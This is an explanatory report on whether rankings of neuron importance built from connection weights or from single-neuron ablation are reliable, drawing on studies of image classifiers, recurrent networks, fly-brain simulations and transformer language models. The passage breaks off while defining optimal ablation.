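# How reliable are neuron importance rankings based on connectivity or ablation?

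## What does it mean to say that one neuron matters more than another?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units called neurons. Large networks have millions of neurons, too many to study one by one, so researchers rank them by a score and concentrate on the highest-ranked ones. The scores can come from the connections between neurons, or from experiments that remove neurons and measure how much worse the network performs.

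Such rankings have several uses. In circuit analysis, researchers look for a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly contribute to a behaviour. Pruning deletes the lowest-scoring parts to make a network smaller and less compute-intensive. Model editing changes a few of the highest-scoring neurons to alter a stored fact. In lesion studies, neuroscientists silence cells in an animal or a simulation and see which functions fail.

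### Neurons, weights and networks

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough.

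In a feedforward network, the neurons form layers, and the signal passes through them once, from input to output. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, a type of feedforward network that applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Studies of these networks often treat a filter as a single unit.

A recurrent network has loops. Its neurons feed back into one another, and the network updates all of them at every time step:

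h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + input)

The vector h(t) holds the activations at time t, and the entry Wᵢⱼ of the matrix W is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. Because the same W applies at every step, a disturbance in one neuron can spread to neurons several links away and can grow or die out on the way. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of this type to stop at a reward on a virtual track. On trials without a cue at the reward, the network had to compute its position by adding up its speed over time.

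The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which is a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write the layer as

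h′ = h + Attn(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. The plus signs are the important part. In a classical feedforward network each layer replaces the representation that came before it, whereas a transformer layer adds to it, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses to introduce the architecture. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks have added since. Surveys usually credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

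The neurons of a transformer sit inside the MLP blocks, which compute

MLP(h) = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each entry of f(W₁h + b₁) is one neuron's activation. The neuron takes its input from the residual stream through one row of W₁ and adds its activation times one column of W₂ back to the stream. Many recent models use gated MLPs, where the activation is more complicated, but each neuron still adds its activation times its output weights (*Weight Patching*, 2026).

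This report calls a single coordinate of the residual stream a residual unit rather than a neuron, because it holds a running total and applies no function of its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, likewise reserve the word "neuron" for the outputs of an element-wise nonlinear function. They explain that if two weight matrices follow each other with nothing nonlinear between them, one can rotate the vector in the middle and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the output. The individual coordinates of such a vector therefore have no special status. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate removes that freedom, so it makes more sense to ask what an individual neuron does.

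### Ranking by connections

A connectivity-based ranking uses the weights or links alone. Nobody has to run the network. The common measures are these:

- Number of links, or degree: how many connections enter or leave the neuron. This works for sparse wiring such as a brain's. In a fully connected layer every neuron has the same degree.
- Summed absolute weight: the total of |Wᵢⱼ| over the neuron's incoming links, its outgoing links or both.
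- Weight norm: usually the square root of the sum of squared weights, which favours a few large weights over many small ones.
- Eigenvector centrality: a score under which a neuron ranks high if it sends strong links to other neurons that rank high. The scores solve cⱼ = (1/λ) Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| cᵢ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights. A version for incoming links swaps the indices.

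These measures can rank the same neurons differently. A neuron with four outgoing weights of 1 has a summed weight of 4 and a norm of 2. A neuron with a single outgoing weight of 3 scores 3 on both, so it ranks second by summed weight and first by norm. Eigenvector centrality also needs loops, because in a strictly feedforward network every eigenvalue of the full wiring matrix is zero and the equation has no useful solution. It is therefore used mostly for recurrent networks and brains.

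All of these scores rest on the assumption that parts with larger numerical values often have more effect on the computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of language-model methods, and class such scores as a lightweight heuristic, suitable for a first pass before stricter tests. The assumption has some support from practice. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review of methods common to neuroscience and machine learning, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) listed summed absolute weight among the best signals then available for choosing which convolutional units to prune.

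### Ranking by removal

Ablation is the experimental alternative, borrowed from neuroscience, where researchers silence a cell and measure the effect. Barrett and colleagues point out that silencing single neurons is technically hard in animals. It is easy in artificial networks because the experimenter has access to every weight and activation.

The basic procedure, single ablation, goes as follows. The researcher runs the intact network on a set of test inputs and records how well it does. Next they pick one neuron, fix its activation at a chosen value (often zero, though the choice can change the result) and run the network again on the same inputs, so that everything downstream of the neuron recomputes. The score of neuron i is the difference:

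score(i) = loss with aᵢ fixed − loss of the intact network

Then they restore the neuron and move on to the next.

The loss measures error, but researchers can use other quantities instead. Accuracy is a common choice, but it is coarse. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The usual loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, while accuracy does not change, because the answer is still correct. An accuracy-based ranking can therefore leave many neurons tied at zero. Researchers may also use a measure specific to the task. Hawes and Nolan scored each neuron by how far silencing it moved their agent's most likely stopping point on the track.

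Zhang and colleagues call such interventions the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, but they note that the network has to run again for every component tested, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Three meanings of "drives behaviour"

A researcher who calls a neuron important may have any of three claims in mind.

In one sense, a neuron matters if it is necessary, meaning that an otherwise intact network fails or does worse without it. Single ablation, which removes only that neuron, measures this directly. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from a simulation of the fly nervous system. In a circuit of 148 neurons that produces walking, removing any one of three interneurons (cells that are neither inputs nor motor outputs) made the circuit fail.

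A neuron can also matter through its influence, meaning that a small change in its activity alters what the network does later. Derivatives measure this influence. In a recurrent network, the influence over a single step is given by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each neuron's activity with respect to every neuron's activity one step earlier. Derivatives can also estimate the effect of ablation with little computation, since the output changes by roughly the gradient times the change in activation. The estimate is good for small changes, but removing a neuron often changes its activation by a large amount.

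The last is the neuron's average contribution to performance across many damaged versions of the network, each missing a different set of other neurons. The Shapley value is the standard way to compute this average.

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Neurons A and B both feed a neuron P with weight 1. Neuron C feeds a neuron Q with weight 2. The activations of P and Q rise with their input up to 1 and then stay there. Neuron D feeds the output directly with weight 10, and the output is P + Q + 10D. On one input, A, B and C each have activation 1 and D has activation 0, so the output is 2.

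| Neuron | Outgoing weight | Drop in output if set to zero | Effect of a small increase, per unit | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

D has the largest weight and all of the influence, but removing it changes nothing because it was silent on this input. C is the only neuron whose removal alone does harm, but its influence is zero because Q is already at its ceiling. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, treat this saturation as a central obstacle to understanding networks, because the output can depend crucially on a quantity while the gradient for it is close to zero. Removing either A or B alone does no harm because each covers for the other, but removing both would halve the output, and only the average assigns them any importance.

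None of the four columns is a mistake. A ranking can be right about necessity and wrong about influence, and the sections that follow name the sense that each experiment tests. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, took similar care with different measures. They compared the largest weights with those whose removal hurt accuracy most, perturbed weights, and retrained networks after deletion, and they reported the three results separately as complementary rather than interchangeable. (Their "neuron" is a single weight, a much smaller thing than a neuron in the usual sense.)

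Importance also depends on the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task in their walking model, the best solutions they found kept 155 and 149 neurons. Every solution had to keep the inputs and motor outputs. Among the other neurons, the two solutions had just 3 of 11 in common.

### Comparing rankings and checking them

Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree over the whole list. One replaces each score by its rank and takes the difference dᵢ between neuron i's two ranks. For n neurons without ties,

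ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the neurons in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. Pearson correlation uses the scores rather than their ranks, so a few neurons with extreme scores can dominate it.

Two rankings can agree closely overall and still disagree about which neurons matter most. If two rankings of 1,000 neurons are identical except that the first fifty neurons in one have changed places with the next fifty, their Spearman correlation is above 0.99, but their top-fifty lists share no neurons. Researchers who care about the top therefore also report top-k overlap, the fraction of the first k neurons that the two lists share. Two unrelated rankings of N neurons overlap by about k/N, as Chen and colleagues note for their own version of the measure. For the top fifty of 1,000 that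 is 5 percent, and an observed overlap means little unless it is compared with that figure.

Two rankings can agree without either being right. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four importance scores for the filters of an image classifier with the effect of ablating one filter at a time on 100 images. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.07 for raw activation to 0.92 for activation times gradient. Conductance, the score they proposed, sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and reached 0.79. They warned that the comparison favors activation times gradient, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient.

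Researchers have something closer to ground truth when they know the mechanism in advance. Theorists build some transformers by hand, choosing every weight, so they know the role of each part. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a typical construction in which each layer fills in coordinates that were previously zero, like successive lines of a simple program. For some very small systems, researchers can instead test every possible subset of neurons, as Mahdavi and colleagues did to check their search methods.

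The usual check for an ordinary trained network is to remove the top-ranked group of neurons and, separately, a random group of the same size. If the ranking has found necessary neurons, removing the top-ranked group should do clearly more harm. Rankings by connectivity need a further control, because removing well-connected neurons also removes more connections. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) includes both controls. The simulated network's peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 11 after removal of the hubs, the 7.5 percent of excitatory neurons with the most connections. It was about 17 after removal of the same number of random neurons, and about 13 after removal of as many random connections as the hubs had carried. Removing the hubs did more harm than removing the same number of random connections, but most of the gap between hubs and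 random neurons disappears when the number of lost connections is equal.

The reverse experiment keeps the top group and removes everything else, which tests whether the group is sufficient for the behaviour, a harder standard to meet. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of the fly's visual system, measured the exact effect of removing each of 604 connections, then kept only the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. The model needed a median of 320 connections to respond correctly to moving patterns again. With a gradient-based ranking, which takes less computation, it needed all 604.

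## Are the most strongly connected neurons the most important ones?

Ranking neurons by their connections is attractive because it needs no data and because a neuron affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights. If those weights are all zero, the neuron has no effect.

The same reasoning covers weights that are merely small. Let a be the neuron's activation and w_out the vector of its outgoing weights. Setting the activation to zero changes the inputs of the next layer by

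−a · w_out

and the size of this change is |a| times the norm of w_out. If the norm is tiny and the activation is not unusually large, the next layer hardly changes. On the incoming side, a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has the same activation on every input. One can delete it and add its fixed contribution to the constants of the next layer, and the network's output stays exactly as it was.

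All of this shows only that very weakly connected neurons are dispensable. Strongly connected neurons could still be unimportant, because their effect also depends on a, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

### Evidence that connections predict importance

Some of the best support comes from simulated networks with hubs. In the hub experiment of *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, the number of lost connections explained most of the damage to the signal-to-noise ratio. But in a second test on the same networks, losing the hubs weakened the response to a stimulus much more than losing random connections did. The researchers stimulated 20 excitatory neurons for 25 milliseconds and recorded the firing rate of the whole population. It peaked at about 50 spikes per second in the intact network, at 38 after the loss of random connections,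 and at only 10 after the loss of the hubs. Without its hubs, the network also took about 100 milliseconds from the start of the stimulus to reach its peak, instead of 50.

So the hubs of this network are necessary for passing a signal on quickly, and the number of connections they have does not explain why. But the conditions favoured connectivity as a measure of importance. The researchers built the hubs into the wiring, and most of the excitatory connections started with the same weight, so a neuron's degree was a good guide to its total strength. Training does not guarantee that relationship between degree and strength.

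In an early study, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and removed the 20 neurons in its first hidden layer one at a time. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while others had almost no effect. The researchers then looked for a property of the weights that would predict the damage, and found one in how much a neuron's incoming weights had changed during training. They measured this change with the Mann-Whitney test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Four of the 20 neurons had incoming weights that looked much as they had before training, and removing any of these four did little harm. The trend held across 20 further networks, with 400 neurons in all.

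This is evidence that weights carry information about necessity, but the score is unusual. It measures how much the weights changed during training rather than how large they are, so it requires a copy of the weights from before training. The test responds mainly to a shift of the whole distribution up or down, and can miss weights that have spread out evenly around zero.

### Large weights and accuracy in image classifiers

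Chen and colleagues directly tested whether larger weights matter more. They trained LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network) and two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on the image datasets CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, and Mini-ImageNet, with 100. They then ranked each network's weights by absolute value and divided the ranking into ten bands of equal size. Zeroing a single weight removes one connection and leaves the rest of the neuron working, so their results are only indirect evidence about neurons.

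They first set one weight at a time to zero and recorded the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25 percent of the tenth of weights with the greatest effect on accuracy were also in the top tenth by size. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10 percent, so size is informative, but nearly three quarters of the weights that mattered most for accuracy were outside the top tenth by size. Agreement was no better within the top 1 to 2 percent on CIFAR-10, though it was on Mini-ImageNet. The overlaps given for the lower bands are hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, the ten values have to average 1 because both lists contain every weight by the last band, yet the highest value reported for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25.

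Chen and colleagues also warn that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. Their CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could take only 6,001 values, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Nearly all of the weights must therefore tie with others in the ablation ranking, and the order within a tie is arbitrary. An arbitrary order agrees with any other ranking only by chance, so some of the low overlap may come from the ablation scores rather than the weights. Chen and colleagues consider the overlap most reliable for the small LeNet.

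Their second experiment avoids this problem by changing a whole band at once. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
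| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

The comparison in the last two rows favors large weights, because multiplying or dividing changes a large weight by more than a small one. In the first two rows, all weights change by the same amount, and changing the largest tenth still does several times more damage than changing a random tenth. This is good evidence that the network is sensitive to its largest weights as a group, but the pattern does not hold in every setting. When the researchers subtracted a constant from weights in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, the loss was 21.37 points for each of three bands of fairly small weights, compared with 15.69 for the largest band. The paper has no repeated runs or error estimates, so it is unclear how much this exception matters.

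In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one band of weights to zero, held it there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After losing their largest tenth of weights, the two ResNets fell to about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and did not recover. The paper's abstract gives a milder figure for this loss, 10 to 20 percent below the original accuracy. The networks recovered after losing any other band. When the researchers divided the top tenth into slices, removing a narrow slice around the top 0.1 percent caused the lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing any other slice.

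Taken at face value, this means that a few of the very largest weights are hard to replace but most of the top tenth are not. The authors note that deleting the largest tenth of the weights also removes much of the network's capacity, which may be part of why retraining failed. The ranking also pools all layers. Weights usually start out larger in layers with fewer inputs, so a weight may rank near the top as much because of which layer it is in as because of its role there.

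### Why weights alone cannot fix a ranking

Better experiments would not remove a more basic difficulty, which affects any network with ReLU neurons. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by any number c > 0 multiplies its output by the same number:

ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z)

Take a neuron with incoming weights w_in, constant b and outgoing weights w_out. Multiply w_in and b by c, and the activation becomes c·a. Now divide w_out by c. What the neuron passes on is

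(c · a) · (w_out / c) = a · w_out

exactly as before. The network computes the same function on every possible input, although the neuron's weights are different. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives a formal definition of this operation under the name neuron-wise rescaling symmetry.

If two neurons in a layer have outgoing norms of 3 and 2, rescaling the first with c = 3 reduces its outgoing norm to 1 and reverses their ranking. Because c can be different for every neuron, rescaling can put all the neurons in a layer (except any with no outgoing weights) into any order. Incoming norms can be rearranged just as easily. Zero ablation scores stay the same, because removing a neuron still takes away the same contribution. Rescaling can therefore make a ranking by outgoing weight agree or disagree with ablation without changing what the network does.

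Neurons can be rescaled in the gated MLPs of many language models as well as in ReLU networks. Each activation in a gated MLP is the product of a nonlinear term and a linear one, so multiplying the linear term's weights by c and dividing the neuron's output weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, showed how much this can affect a pruning method. He rescaled each unit in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, which changed the outputs by no more than 0.00001. He selected the highest-scoring half of the units before and after rescaling and measured the Jaccard overlap of the two selections, which is the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two random halves have an overlap of about 0.33. When he scored units by weight magnitude, the overlap was 0.36 for a small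 convolutional network and 0.35 for a larger one, so the two selections were about as different as random ones. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlaps were only slightly higher.

Training does not produce random factors like these, so the experiment is a worst case. A common way of training in fact favours particular scales. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, for example the sum of their squares. For one neuron, leaving the constant b aside, the penalty after rescaling is

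c² ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² / c²

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Its value there is 2 ‖w_in‖ ‖w_out‖. The penalty thus pushes each neuron towards equal incoming and outgoing norms, and then both norms give the same ranking as their product, which the rescaling of that neuron cannot alter.

Weights should therefore be a better guide to importance in networks trained with such a penalty, and Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* They trained digit classifiers of various widths and compared each hidden neuron's mean absolute weight, incoming and outgoing, with its Shapley value for accuracy. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, and rose in wider ones. With a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, it was high at every width. Dixit and colleagues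 offer a simpler explanation than balanced norms, which is that the penalty shrinks the weights of neurons that contribute little. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

### Measures that survive rescaling

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its degree, since it neither adds nor removes links, but degree cannot distinguish neurons in a fully connected layer. Rescaling does change eigenvector centrality. In a recurrent ReLU network, rescaling a neuron by c divides its outgoing score by c. It also changes the gradient, because a one-unit change in the neuron's activation now has 1/c of its former effect on the output. Activation times gradient stays the same because the factors of c cancel.

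Rescaling neurons doesn't change the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms in a network with one hidden layer, but it can in deeper networks. Suppose that neuron i feeds neuron j in the next layer. Rescaling j multiplies all of j's incoming weights by c, and one of those is an outgoing weight of i, so the product for i changes even though i was not rescaled.

A measure that survives in full has to follow the connections all the way from input to output. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use the product of the weights along each path. Every neuron on the path contributes c once on the way in and 1/c once on the way out, so the factors cancel. For a network with a single output and no constants, they write

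output = Σ (input at the start of the path) × (product of the weights along it) × (1 if every neuron on it is active, otherwise 0)

where the sum runs over all paths. This suggests a score for a neuron: add up the absolute products of all the paths through it. With one hidden layer, the score is simply the neuron's summed absolute incoming weight times its summed absolute outgoing weight. (In recurrent networks the paths can loop, which makes influence through longer paths a subject of its own.)

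Such a score leaves out the last factor in the formula, which depends on the input. A neuron with large weights and a very negative constant b may never be active on real data, and then its true contribution is zero however strong its paths are. The score also ignores sign, because it adds absolute values. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 5 and −5 to two active neurons that each feed the output with weight 1. Its contributions cancel exactly, but the score counts them as 10 for each unit of incoming weight.

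Bringing in activity means giving up the main advantage of connectivity, because someone has to run the network on data. The score that Asiaee proposes does this cheaply:

score = Var(a) × ‖w_out‖²

Here Var(a) is the variance of the neuron's activation over a sample of inputs. Replacing the activation by its mean ā changes the next layer's inputs by (ā − a) · w_out, and the average squared length of that change is the variance times the squared norm. A neuron that never switches on scores zero. Rescaling the neuron multiplies the variance by c² and divides the squared norm by c², so the score stays the same, and in the rescaling test ranking by this score selected the same units every time. But that test used the last hidden layer. Earlier in a network, rescaling the next layer's neurons changes ‖w_out‖, so the score is open to the same objection as the product of norms. It also measures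 a change in the next layer's inputs, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

The choice of score can make little difference in practice. Asiaee also removed a quarter, a half and three quarters of the neurons from the last MLP block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with an accuracy of 84.62 percent. Before any retraining, the accuracy was between 83.2 and 84.6 percent whether he chose the neurons by weight magnitude, by activation variance, by his own score or at random. When a random choice works this well, successful pruning is not evidence that a ranking has found the important neurons.

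### Large weights in language models

In two cases from language models, large weights are associated with unexpected effects. The first involves neurons in the last MLP block of a transformer. After this block, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its entries. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits determine each token's probability.

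Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but add almost nothing to the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, this is because the unembedding matrix shrinks about a dozen directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream almost to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

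They change the scale. A large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to roughly zero still raises the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of about 98 percent. If the scale doubles, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to about 88 percent. The model still ranks the same token first, but with less confidence.

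Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing neurons at their mean activation and measuring the change in loss, once with LayerNorm's divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the change in loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, it was much smaller with the divisor held fixed, in some cases only a small fraction of the full effect. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

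Whether such neurons count as important depends on the measure. They rank high by weight norm and low by direct effect on the logits, while ablating them clearly affects the loss but has little effect on which token the model predicts. Weight norm was the useful clue here. The researchers reasoned that, since training penalises large weights, a neuron that keeps them probably has a use. They would not have found such a neuron by ranking on direct effect.

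However, that use depends on the rest of the network. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Medium in which a linear operation replaces LayerNorm. The same three neurons ranked as the top entropy neurons in both this version and the original, based on high norm and uniform effect on the logits, but removing them from the modified model no longer affected the loss. The extra training may explain some of the decline, since the neurons also became weaker in a control model that received this training but kept LayerNorm.

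The second case is about links rather than neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from the AI company Anthropic. They calculated how strongly each component acts on every other through the residual stream, and called each of these strengths a virtual weight. For example, the dot product of the vector that one token writes into the stream and the vector that reads out another token is a virtual weight that measures how much the first token directly raises the logit of the second. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its stream, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and learning useful links also creates unwanted ones. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

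For example, the token "IN" has a larger virtual weight to "utions" than to any other next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To see how common this is, Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, and helpfulness is the rise in loss when the weight is removed. They found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. The link from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN", mainly because other parts of the model lower the logit of "utions" at the same time. When they deleted the least effective 70 percent of all virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 (the model's loss at the end of training was about 3.3).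 Deleting weights by magnitude instead raised the loss far more at every deletion level they tried.

A connectivity score that sums links like these counts the harmful ones along with the useful ones, which is one reason researchers who trace circuits often score links on particular prompts instead. Some large virtual weights are helpful, though, such as the largest weights of one unit that responds to Chinese text, which link it to an East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Turner and colleagues could tell this case from the "IN" case only by measuring what the weights did on real text.

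## Does removing neurons one at a time find the ones that matter?

Single ablation tests necessity, and it does so on real inputs, so it can measure what the weights alone leave open.

An ablation result applies only to the network as trained. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that ablation cannot show whether the network had to develop a neuron it now needs. A network trained without that neuron might have found another solution that works just as well.

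Single ablation can give wrong results even when it is used only to test whether a neuron is necessary. The performance measure may not detect the damage, and the value that replaces the neuron's activation can cause damage of its own. Other neurons or later layers can compensate for the loss, and a limited test set adds noise to every score.

### Damage that an average hides

An early dispute about ablation concerned class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image. They are easy to interpret, so researchers had paid them a lot of attention. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether they are also important. They scored each unit by

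selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the effect on the test loss. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

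Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but also measured accuracy on each class separately. They trained one network, the early deep convolutional network AlexNet, to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over classes, so a drop of 0.2 points amounts to about 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and these two classes account for roughly half of that. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

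Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, replied that this correlation was significant but weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a unit's summed absolute weight was a better guide, since it was the only property they tested that predicted damage to both overall accuracy and the worst-affected class.

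Later tests have mostly counted against selectivity as a sign of a neuron's importance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective units first reduced accuracy less than removing units in random order. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the limits of ablation by adding a term to the training loss that discourages selectivity, which tests whether a network needs selective units to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists their study among those that question whether selectivity matters to how a network functions.

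The finding about single classes matters more for ablation rankings in general than the outcome of this dispute. A neuron near the bottom of a ranking by overall accuracy can be near the top for one class. Meyes and colleagues likewise found some neurons that mattered for most digits and others that mattered only for particular ones. Researchers can avoid this problem with almost no extra work by keeping the results for each class separate, since the same ablation run already produces them.

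### What to put in the neuron's place

Later layers respond to whatever value replaces the neuron's activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, therefore separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the neuron carried about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

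Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and later layers use the difference to classify statements as true or false. Fixing the activation at 2 removes this information. Fixing it at 0 instead gives later layers an unusually strong signal for "false", so removing the neuron seems to greatly reduce accuracy on true statements and improve it on false ones.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale. They pair each statement with a partner of the opposite truth value and give a replacement value v the dose

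λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the signal, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation. In the example, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on a true statement and +2 on a false one. Real activations vary from pair to pair, so the same replacement value gives a different dose for each pair, and the dose can be very large when the two activations are nearly equal.

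Researchers have tried several replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on some other input.
- Peak ablation uses its most common activation, read from a histogram.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation. They suppose that a neuron has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving its activation away from this value adds noise. The mean can be a poor estimate of the resting value. For instance, if a neuron's activations form two clusters, the mean may lie between them, at a value the neuron almost never takes.

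They tested the idea on coordinates inside attention heads rather than on MLP neurons. These are the accuracies, in percent, after they removed a random half of the coordinates from two language models, Mistral 7B and RoBERTa, and from ViT, an image transformer:

| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
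| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did slightly better than the other methods in the two language models, while in ViT there was no significant difference between peak, mean and zero ablation. With 90 percent of neurons removed, however, zero ablation did better than peak ablation in RoBERTa, leaving an accuracy of 11.2 percent compared with 6.4 percent. Resampling did far more damage than the other methods, but most of the replacement activations came from artificial inputs such as random characters or pixels. Researchers usually take them from real data, which should be less disruptive.

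Whether zero or mean ablation does more harm also varies between networks. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did considerably more harm than zero ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found that mean ablation did slightly less harm in a few of its fully connected networks.

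Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, settles the choice by definition. The replacement is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

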